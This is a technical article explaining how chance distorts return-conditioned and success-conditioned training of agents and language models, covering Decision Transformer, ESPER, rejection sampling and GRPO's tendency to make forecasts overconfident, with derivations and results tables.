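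Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a return-conditioned Decision Transformer and with CQL. CQL estimates the average return of each action, so it counts losses as well as wins. They tested all three methods on the gambles, the board game Connect Four and 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. The opponent in Connect Four plays well but has a 20 per cent chance of not using the rightmost column. In 2048 the agent wins by making a tile of 128. The figures are each method's best average result over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets, and 1 is the highest average any policy could reach.

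| Task | ESPER | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | −0.02 (0.24) |
| Connect Four | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.07) |
| 2048 | 0.81 (0.06) | 0.70 (0.09) | 0.57 (0.05) |

In Connect Four, the return-conditioned agent sometimes played as if the opponent were certain to neglect the rightmost column, because the opponent had done so in many of the recorded wins. In 2048, it did not distinguish wins that came from good play from those that came from lucky tiles, whereas ESPER's clusters corresponded to random and expert play. CQL did worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so a method that in principle handles the gambling example correctly can still do worse in practice for other reasons. Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the weakness that ESPER corrects. The results also come from only three runs, though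 the gaps on the gambles and in Connect Four are large compared with the spread.

### Separating actions from chance

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER's clustering accounts for random changes in the situation but not for randomness in the reward. They also object that ESPER gives the same label to quite different ways of playing if their average returns are equal, so the policy may blend them into something that works like neither.

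Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the return with a learned code $z$ that summarises what happens later in the trajectory. Training forces the code to satisfy

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current situation. MI stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The code may therefore contain information about what the agent will do, but none about rewards or situations that the history and the action leave to chance.

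The codes have no natural order from bad to good, so the developer can't simply ask for a high one. Instead, a separate network learns the average return that goes with each code. When the agent starts a task, the program draws many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return. Yang and colleagues prove that this prediction equals the average return the policy actually obtains if the recordings reflect the true odds and the networks fit them without error. In practice, the networks only approximate the constraint.

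In the test with the good and the bad action, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score at all the odds they tried. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways instead of moving where it intended. The recordings came from a fairly good policy, to which the researchers added random actions:

| Share of random actions in the recordings | Result |
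|---|---|
| 30% | Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well |
| 50% | Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness |
| 70% | Decision Transformer was little better than plain imitation; Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy |

The damage from luck depends on the quality of the policy that produced the trajectories. If most of its actions were sound, most of the successes come from sound actions. A poor policy makes many mistakes, and the model copies the ones that succeed by chance.

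### The conditions for success

A world with a little chance in it need not ruin return conditioning, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues calculate how much it can tolerate. Their theorem has three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting situation, the recordings reach the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action has a usual result, and departs from it with probability at most $\epsilon$.
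- **Consistent targets.** The request goes down by each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

For a task of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the average gap between the return requested and the return obtained is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

In a ten-step task where one recording in ten achieved the target return, the gap is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 if an action doesn't have its usual result once in a thousand times. If that happens once in a hundred times, the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 10. Asking for a rare, very high return is risky because a smaller $\alpha$ makes the bound larger. The resulting policy is optimal if $\epsilon$ is zero, the recordings cover the target, and the target is the best achievable return.

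Coverage can be hard to get even when the recorded policy's own choices are the only source of randomness. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the right first move leads to a state where one action earns a reward of 1 per step, and the wrong first move leads to a state where one action earns 0.5. The recorded policy took the rewarded action only a tenth of the time in the better state, but half the time in the poorer one. Any modest total therefore came more often from the wrong first move, and only totals above $H/2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, point to the right one. With 20 steps, at most one recording in ten billion reaches such a total. Dynamic programming methods such as CQL work out the value of each step separately and combine the results, so they need examples of the individual steps but not a complete high-scoring run.

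Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations without random dynamics. On most of the standard datasets they tried, methods based on dynamic programming beat return conditioning, most clearly in mazes where the agent had to combine parts of different recordings. Decision Transformer did best on a small, high-quality set of human demonstrations of handling a pen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents these conditions as the reason the method can copy lucky trajectories. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that Decision Transformer inherits the limits of its dataset.

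### When training repeats

So far the set of recordings has been fixed, but Schmidhuber's method and that of Kumar and colleagues can also collect new attempts with each new policy. This repetition does not reliably correct the early mistakes. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can undo a policy that was already optimal.

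In their example, an agent has to reach one of two places, A or B, and has one action for each. Each action leads to its own place 60 per cent of the time and to the other 40 per cent. The best policy always uses the action that matches the goal, so it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If this policy makes 1,000 attempts, half aimed at A and half at B, about 500 end at B. Of these, about 300 used the action for B, and about 200 used the action for A and reached B by chance.

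The training procedure ignores what each attempt was aiming for and labels it with the place it reached. All 500 attempts become examples of how to reach B, so a policy trained on them uses the action for A 40 per cent of the time when asked for B. Its success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52,$$

hardly better than choosing at random. Further rounds leave it at 0.52, as does a larger sample. A policy that starts out choosing at random rises from 0.50 to the same 0.52, so the procedure slightly improves a useless policy and spoils a perfect one.

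Relabelling causes the failure. If the procedure had kept only the attempts that reached their intended goal, every attempt aimed at B would have used the action for B, and the policy would have remained optimal. Relabelling is attractive because it turns failures into usable data, and it does no harm when chance plays no part. Štrupl and colleagues point out that Schmidhuber had reserved this procedure for deterministic environments. Later implementations, including the one in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), were also used in random environments, but often still produced useful policies. Štrupl and colleagues did not settle when that happens, and *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to the question for a wider group of methods that includes Decision Transformers trained on new attempts.

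### Why standard benchmarks hid the problem

Paster and colleagues blame the choice of tests. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning mostly compared methods on Atari video games and simulated robots, which are deterministic or nearly so. An agent can do well there by repeating a sequence of actions that scored well before. Chen and colleagues evaluated Decision Transformer mainly on these two kinds of tasks.

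They also trained a model to imitate only the highest-scoring part of the robot recordings, and with the best cut-off it did about as well as Decision Transformer. On the medium-quality recordings of a walking robot, for example, imitating the top 10 per cent scored 78.8, against 74.0 for Decision Transformer and 77.3 for imitating everything. Selecting by score was harmless in that setting because the simulator added no randomness of its own, so a high score was good evidence of good actions.

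Researchers had to add chance to their test tasks to see the failure. Paster and colleagues created three new tasks. Yang and colleagues added noise to the actions of the simulated robots, and Dichotomy of Control then generally did better than Decision Transformer. Paster and colleagues expect the same problem in conversation, driving and navigating unfamiliar places, where other people or hidden facts affect what happens next. A language model writing out a mathematical solution is closer to the Atari player, since its environment adds no chance. But when the model trades on a market or calls software that sometimes fails, some of its successes would not recur if it repeated the same actions.

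## Can imitating successes still improve a model?

Return conditioning can teach a model to gamble, but a closely related method, rejection sampling, is a standard step in training language models. Rejection sampling is a form of success conditioning in which the developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) only on successful attempts. Russo works out what this achieves when some of the successes are due to luck.

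### From STaR to software agents

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, a few worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering each training question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, used the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch of reasoning, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising. The model initially got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds it scored 89.5 per cent on additions of numbers with up to five digits, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained to answer without reasoning.

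Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning which leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning which doesn't, so they filtered by the final answer and didn't check the reasoning itself. One of their tests, CommonsenseQA, offers five choices per question, so a blind guess passes the filter one time in five.

Developers now apply the same filter to agents. *Marathoner* (2026) had a teacher model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, then fine-tuned a second model on the 40,820 successful attempts. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) partly guards against lucky guesses by having the model attempt each question four times and favouring questions on which the retained attempts agree about the answer.

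### What one round does

Let $\pi_0$ be the old policy. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of success after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ if the old policy makes all later choices, and let $V(s)$ be the average of these chances over the old policy's actions. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\,P(R=1 \mid s,a)}{P(R=1 \mid s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

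Imitating only successful attempts multiplies each action's probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between the 60 per cent bet and the 40 per cent bet. In 1,000 attempts, it wins about 300 times on the better bet and 200 times on the worse one. A model that imitates these wins takes the better bet 60 per cent of the time. Although it has copied 200 lucky attempts, its success rate rises from 50 to 52 per cent because the better bet produced more wins.

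For a single decision, the proof that this always works takes one line. The new policy's success rate is

$$\sum_a \pi_+(a)\,Q(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{V} = V + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V},$$

where the mean and variance are over the old policy's actions. A variance can't be negative, so the success rate can't fall. In longer tasks the same calculation applies at each step, and Russo proves that improving all the steps together gains at least as much.

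Russo also proves that three quantities are equal in every situation:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_+}[Q] - V}{V}}_{\text{relative improvement}} = \underbrace{\sum_a \frac{(\pi_+(a) - \pi_0(a))^2}{\pi_0(a)}}_{\text{size of the policy change}} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{V}\right)^2}_{\text{action-influence}}$$

The improvement here assumes that the old policy makes the later choices. Action-influence measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. Across the two bets, the chance of success has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average of 0.5, so action-influence is (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04, which matches the 4 per cent rise from 50 to 52.

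The middle quantity, the chi-squared divergence, is useful because a developer can estimate it by comparing the two models' predictions on successful attempts already collected, without running the new model or labelling anything. A small divergence means that the new model has barely improved. However, the equality holds for exact conditioning, and Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large training runs.

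The result also shows that success conditioning is a trust-region method, meaning that it looks for the best policy within a limited distance of the old one. Action-influence sets this limit automatically, whereas users of the algorithms TRPO and PPO choose it themselves.

### Many rounds for a small difference

Russo's example of slow progress is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with one lever that pays out 49.5 per cent of the time and another that pays out 50.5 per cent of the time. A policy that pulls them equally often succeeds half the time. After one exact round, it pulls the better lever 50.5 per cent of the time and succeeds 50.005 per cent of the time, which closes 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy.

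Repeating the round compounds the gain. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. From an even start, putting 99 per cent on the better arm takes

$$k = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(0.505/0.495)} \approx 230 \text{ rounds}.$$

The 60 and 40 per cent bets need only 12. Luck slows learning when the actions are nearly equal, but the better action's share still rises every round.

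In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that in a wide class of tasks, repeated exact rounds of imitating successes approach the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already tried. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had proved a similar result for an equivalent update in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. Repetition also fixes one of the failures of offline imitation. A single round left a rarely tried action that succeeds 90 per cent of the time only as likely as a common action that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A second round, on new attempts, would raise the better action's share to 90 per cent, and a third to about 99 per cent.

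Other methods are much faster. A learner that knows both arms' success rates can pick the better arm immediately, and Brun and Sun describe their own convergence rates as slow by comparison. They also see the slowness as an advantage, because small changes keep learning stable. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) let the developer set the speed by raising the factor that favours good actions to a chosen power. In the bandit, raising the success rates to the power of 230 would do in one step what otherwise takes 230 rounds. In their robot-control experiments, stronger weighting improved results up to a point, but it also moved the policy further from the behaviour in the data.

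All these round counts assume unlimited data. The first round raises the better arm's share by half a percentage point, and sampling noise in a small batch could easily lower it instead.

Success conditioning also cannot discover an action that the old policy never takes, since zero multiplied by any success rate is zero. Rare actions can spread, but slowly. If the better arm starts with a 1 per cent share instead of 50, reaching 99 per cent takes about 460 rounds. Zelikman and colleagues met the limit on discovery when their model stopped solving new problems. To address it, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, fine-tunes repeatedly on verified successes and then switches to reinforcement learning to get past a plateau.

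### When success means a high score

Russo's guarantee covers only what the filter counts as success. If a task ends in a score, the developer can preserve the guarantee for the average score by rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 and labelling each attempt a success with a probability equal to its score. An attempt that scored 0.9 then has a 90 per cent chance of entering the training set. A policy's success rate equals its average score under this method, so raising one raises the other. Russo calls such labels faithful.

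A common alternative is return thresholding, which counts every attempt above a cut-off as a success. Russo tests it on a bandit with 100 arms and an old policy that pulls them equally often. One arm is reliable: its payoffs average 0.9 and stay close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 and are volatile, with payoffs that tend to fall near 0 or near 1. In his notation the reliable arm follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution and each volatile arm a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution, with *a* between 0.3 and 0.7. If *a* is 0.5 for all the volatile arms, one exact round has these effects:

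| What counts as success | Reliable arm's success rate | Volatile arm's success rate | Reliable arm's new share | New average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payoff above 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The old policy gave the reliable arm a 1 per cent share and averaged 0.504. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 beat faithful labels because they separate the arms more sharply. Above about 0.97, the volatile arms cross the threshold more often than the reliable one, so imitation makes the policy worse. Further rounds of imitation at 0.99 would drive the reliable arm's share towards zero.

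Russo expresses the trade-off as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the threshold}}{\text{gain with faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}}{\mathcal I}} \times \mathrm{Corr}(Q, \tilde Q).$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is action-influence under faithful labels and $\tilde{\mathcal I}$ is action-influence under the threshold. The correlation is between each action's average score, $Q$, and its chance of crossing the threshold, $\tilde Q$. Thresholding helps if it increases action-influence enough to outweigh an imperfect correlation, and it does harm if the correlation is negative.

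The same mismatch explains the failures of return conditioning, because achieving one requested return is a different goal from achieving a high average return. With faithful labels, one round of training on the recordings from the gambling environment would raise the safe option's share from 33 to 42 per cent.

A low threshold can also favour the worse choice. Suppose one trade earns $1 in 95 per cent of cases and loses $50 in the rest, while another earns $2 in 60 per cent of cases and loses $1 in the rest. The first loses $1.55 on average and the second earns 80 cents. If a model tries each equally often, keeping only the profitable attempts would raise the first trade's share of the examples from 50 to 61 per cent.

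Rare high scores are worth pursuing when they reflect something the model did. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give extra weight to attempts that pass thresholds few others reach. With this weighting, policies that initially succeeded 0.01 per cent of the time learned to navigate mazes, while methods that maximise the average reward failed. Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume that the same output always earns the same reward, so all the randomness comes from the policy. In a market or a game of dice, where luck also affects the reward, the same weighting would favour volatile actions.

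### Several goals at once

Relabelling failures as successes at other goals can also break the guarantee. In the earlier example of places A and B, it lowered an optimal policy's success rate from 60 to 52 per cent. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) explain how this can happen by splitting the procedure into two steps. First, pooling attempts at different goals replaces the separate policies with their average. Then imitation reweights the average policy's actions by how often they led to each goal, as in Russo's formula.

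The reweighting always helps, but it may not recover everything the averaging lost. In the example, the average policy uses each action half the time and succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so reweighting recovers only two of the ten lost points. Eysenbach and colleagues give a two-goal example in which a full round lowers the reward by 13 per cent. Neither more data nor a more flexible network would help.

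Their correction trains a second model to imitate all the attempts, regardless of goal. It divides the goal-specific model's probability for an action by the second model's, then multiplies the old policy's probability by this ratio. The ratio is above 1 if the action makes reaching the goal more likely. For place B, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for B's own action and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the other. The old policy never took the other action when aiming for B, so that action's probability stays at zero and the policy stays optimal.

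The correction produced a median improvement of only 3 per cent on an existing set of goal-reaching tasks. The median improvement was 149 per cent when the researchers skewed the actions in the data, and 62 per cent when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the original tasks may have been easy by accident, because the data for those tasks were nearly balanced.

Averaging does no harm if there is only one goal and the agent pursued it in every attempt. Ordinary rejection sampling meets this condition because it judges each answer against the question the model was trying to answer. But some methods for agents relabel attempts with new goals. Learn-by-interact, as described in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), cuts long trajectories into segments and writes a new task to fit each one.

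### Situations that appear mainly in lucky runs

Chance also affects which situations the training data contain. Suppose an agent depends on an outside service that responds half the time. When it responds, the agent completes the task nine times in ten. When it doesn't, the agent has to find another way and succeeds one time in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, 450 succeed with the service and 50 without it, so the service is down in 10 per cent of the successful recordings. But the new policy will find it down half the time.

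Exact conditioning would still learn the right proportions of actions for both situations. A real model makes errors, and it has few examples of recovering from the failed service. Russo bounds the resulting loss:

$$|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)| \le \sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{2}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the success rate, $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, and $\Delta$ is how much worse $\hat\pi$ predicts the actions in successful recordings than the exact policy does. $M$ is the largest ratio, across situations, of how often the exact policy meets a situation to how often that situation appears in the successful recordings. For the failed service the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes the bound about 2.2 times as wide as it would be with $M = 1$.

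For a model that writes text without using outside tools, $M$ is 1 because no outside event comes between one token and the next. A policy that picks each token as often as the successful texts did will therefore produce those texts at the same frequencies. If the text alone determines success, one exact round of imitation would raise the success rate to 100 per cent on every training question the old model sometimes got right. Learning is slow in the two-armed bandit because chance affects the outcome after the choice is made.

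Actual training is less exact, since it uses limited samples and what the model learns has to carry over to new questions. An exact imitator would also reproduce any lucky guesses and wrongly accepted answers among the texts marked successful.

### The link to reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling looks different from reinforcement learning in the narrower sense, but the two are closely related. REINFORCE, published by Ronald Williams in 1992, adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that increases its average reward. Russo shows that at the start of a round, before the model has moved, the imitation loss $\ell$ satisfies

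$$-\nabla \ell = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla \rho.$$

The first small step towards imitating the successes therefore also moves the model towards a higher success rate. A developer who collects new attempts after every such step is running REINFORCE. Rejection sampling takes many steps on the same attempts, so the developer doesn't have to generate as many. But training on successes alone keeps the model close to the policy that produced them, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that this restricts progress until the developer samples again.

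The factor $1/\rho$ affects how much each question counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that averaging the gradient over successes alone maximises the logarithm of the success probability. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, compare this with other methods. With large samples, the weight on a question depends on the model's success rate, $p$:

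| Method | What it maximises | Weight at 10% success | Weight at 50% | Weight at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

Rejection sampling puts the most weight on questions the model rarely gets right. This speeds up learning from a rare sound solution, but it amplifies a rare lucky guess just as much. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting over another. All three methods need a model that sometimes succeeds, and for any single question they have the same best policy, one that always succeeds. GRPO's use of failed attempts therefore changes the emphasis and speed of training but not its goal.

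## Does reinforcement learning average luck out?

Reinforcement learning gives a lucky success as much credit as a deserved one, but it takes credit away when the same behaviour fails on a later attempt. Over enough attempts, each action's credit comes to reflect its success rate, provided the training procedure weighs good and bad luck correctly.

### Why the update is right on average

Suppose a policy chooses equally often between a strategy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. It succeeds in 55 per cent of attempts overall, so the training procedure uses 0.55 as its baseline. A success then pushes the policy towards the strategy behind it by 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and a failure pushes the policy away by 0.55. Over 1,000 attempts the pushes add up:

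| Strategy | Successes | Failures | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time | 300 × 0.45 = 135 | 200 × −0.55 = −110 | +25 |
| Succeeds 50% of the time | 250 × 0.45 = 112.5 | 250 × −0.55 = −137.5 | −25 |

Each success of the weaker strategy counts for as much as a success of the better one, but its failures outweigh them.

The same holds for any number of actions. If $Q(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$, the policy's average reward is $\rho = \sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)$, and its gradient is

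$$\nabla\rho = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big].$$

$Q(a)$ is unknown during training, so the procedure uses $R$, the reward that one attempt happened to earn. $R$ may be far from $Q(a)$ on any single attempt, but it equals $Q(a)$ on average, which makes it an unbiased estimate. The baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the action, and a good choice reduces the noise without introducing bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) recommends unbiasedness as a design principle for training language models to reason.

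Averaging removes only the luck that comes from randomness in the environment. A solution whose errors cancel out, or one that a checker consistently misgrades, gets the same reward every time. But a general habit of miscalculating does lose credit, because it fails on most other problems.

### How many attempts it takes

If a developer runs each strategy once, the better one succeeds and the weaker one fails in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of pairs, so the developer ranks the strategies wrongly. The remaining half are ties.

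Telling them apart reliably takes far more attempts. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. By that standard the number of attempts needed for each strategy is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 384,$$

and a slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap. Separating success rates of 50.5 and 49.5 per cent would take about 39,000 attempts of each.

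Reinforcement learning updates the policy without that much certainty. It takes many small steps, and the policy improves because more of them go in the right direction than the wrong one, though a good share are wrong. If the steps are too large, an early run of luck can shift the policy mostly to the weaker strategy, and it then rarely tries the better one. A policy that uses the better strategy in 1 per cent of attempts needs 39,000 attempts to collect 390 examples of it.

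In a long attempt, the early actions also absorb the luck of everything that happens afterwards. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, calculate how much noise a developer could avoid by scoring each segment of an attempt separately. If a segment's score equals the final reward one should expect, on average, once that segment is over, the average update doesn't change and its variance falls by

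$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \text{history to the end of the segment})\big],$$

where $z$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the segment's actions. The variance inside the brackets is the luck still to come. For the 60 per cent strategy, such a score would be 0.6 on every attempt instead of 1 or 0, so chance would add no noise at all. But someone would have to know the 0.6 already.

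Repeated attempts at the same task average out luck only if the luck varies between attempts. A thousand forecasts of one election are all scored against the same result, so averaging out the luck in that result requires forecasts of other elections. Repeating old questions can also cause overfitting. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained their model on each question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass led to severe overfitting, with the model in effect learning the results.

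### Rewarding an honest probability

Forecasting is a clean test of learning from chance because the forecaster can't influence the event. The best it can do is state the right probability, and a reward based only on whether its answer was right doesn't encourage that. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a model that always answers "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time, while one that answers "yes" in 70 per cent of its attempts is right only 58 per cent of the time.

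Training on right-or-wrong rewards favours confident answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such rewards don't penalise guessing and often harm calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Their method has the model state its confidence after reasoning and makes the reward depend partly on that confidence, which improved both accuracy and calibration.

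A proper scoring rule is a reward whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states its true belief. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, so the reward is its negative. If the true probability is $q$, the average reward is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = -(f-q)^2 - q(1-q).$$

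The first term is zero only when $f = q$. The second comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. Another proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

Even with a proper score, an overconfident forecast usually beats the true probability on a single event. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 0.9 scores better than 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. It gains 0.08 in those cases and loses 0.32, four times as much, in the others, so on average it scores 0.04 worse.

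### How GRPO makes forecasts overconfident

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, erases that difference in size. Suppose the model makes two forecasts of the event, 0.7 and 0.9, and earns the negative Brier score for each. The advantage of the 0.9 forecast is then:

| Calculation | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
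| Also divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the mean reward leaves a small update towards the true probability. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes likely and surprising results produce equally large updates. Since the likely result comes up more often, the overall update favours overconfidence.

To see where this leads, suppose a group's forecasts lie close together around $m$, with standard deviation $s$. Over so narrow a range, the score changes nearly in a straight line. If the event happens, a forecast $f$ scores above the group mean by some slope times $(f-m)$, and the scores' standard deviation is the same slope times $s$. The slope cancels and leaves an advantage of $(f-m)/s$. If the event doesn't happen, the same cancellation leaves $-(f-m)/s$. The average advantage is therefore

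$$q\,\frac{f-m}{s} - (1-q)\,\frac{f-m}{s} = (2q-1)\,\frac{f-m}{s}.$$

The direction of the push doesn't depend on the current forecasts. If $q$ is 0.7, the push is upwards whether the forecasts are at 0.7, 0.9 or 0.98, and it vanishes only when $q$ is 0.5. Without the division, the average advantage under the Brier score is $2(q-m)(f-m)$, which pushes the forecasts towards $q$ and stops when they reach it.

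Bereket and Leskovec derive the bias without assuming that the forecasts are close together. In large groups, GRPO's average advantage is approximately

$$\frac{q\,\big(r(f,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-q)\,\big(r(f,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0},$$

where $r(f,y)$ is the score of forecast $f$ when the outcome is $y$, and $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores for that outcome. Without the two divisors, this is the true advantage. In their simulations the estimate stays close to correct while the forecasts are spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99. It starts to favour overconfidence as the forecasts gather around the true probability, and the bias grows as they move past it, so the process feeds itself.

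The bias depends on the whole group having the same outcome. When an agent makes several separate bets, each has its own luck, and a large group contains both wins and losses. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales both by the same factor, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between wins and losses.

### Testing the bias

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own probability of a "yes". A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities for each category and received the log score as its reward. They compared GRPO with three alternatives that don't divide by the standard deviation. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses the mean reward of the group's other attempts. The third was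 GRPO without the division.

Their second test used real experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. The model reasoned in text before giving a percentage. They tested it on genes held out of training and measured overconfidence by expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened.

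| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO ended up giving the lowest available probability to every category below 50 per cent and the highest to every category above it. A developer who tracked accuracy alone would miss this, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50 per cent a forecast falls.

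The gene experiment makes GRPO look somewhat worse than it would in careful use. Bereket and Leskovec picked the best checkpoint for the other three methods and used the same one for GRPO, even though GRPO's score on validation data had begun to fall early in training. Stopping sooner would have limited the damage. The artificial test doesn't have this problem, and the results didn't change when they varied the number of updates per batch or clipped the updates more tightly.

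Turtel and colleagues found the same pattern on real events. Without safeguards, their standard GRPO model made 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 or above 90 per cent, many at exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Removing the division cut that share to 7.9 per cent. But some of the unnormalised model's answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish, and the researchers added penalties for both.

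### Arithmetic answers as coin flips

The true probability of a real event can't be observed, so it is hard to measure what a model loses by learning from outcomes. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, avoided this problem by using arithmetic problems as forecasting questions. Levy took problems with answers between 25 and 75 from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and used them to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, with GRPO. The first version of the training rewarded closeness to the exact answer. The second treated the answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random outcome. For an answer of 60, the target became 100 with a probability of 60 per cent and 0 otherwise, so answering 60 still gave the smallest average squared error. The third rewarded only the correct format.

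| Training signal | Share of answers matching the original |
|---|---|
| Exact answer | about 0.75 |
| Coin flip | about 0.65 (standard deviation 0.025 between runs) |
| Format only | about 0.675 |

The coin-flip figure is the average after 512 examples. One of Levy's first two coin-flip runs ended nearer to the exact-answer result and the other nearer to the format-only result, so Levy repeated the experiment with different random seeds.

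Levy concludes that the noise usually does harm. The evidence is weak, since the coin-flip runs fall only one standard deviation below the format-only result. The advantage of exact answers is much clearer, at about four standard deviations. With only 512 coin flips spread over many different problems, luck also had little chance to average out.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because Levy used GRPO with the division. For an answer of 60, the coin comes up 100 more often than 0, so the division would push a narrow group of answers towards 100. In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division from the outcome-based runs and says this weakens their results. It remains unknown how much of the loss came from noise and how much from bias.

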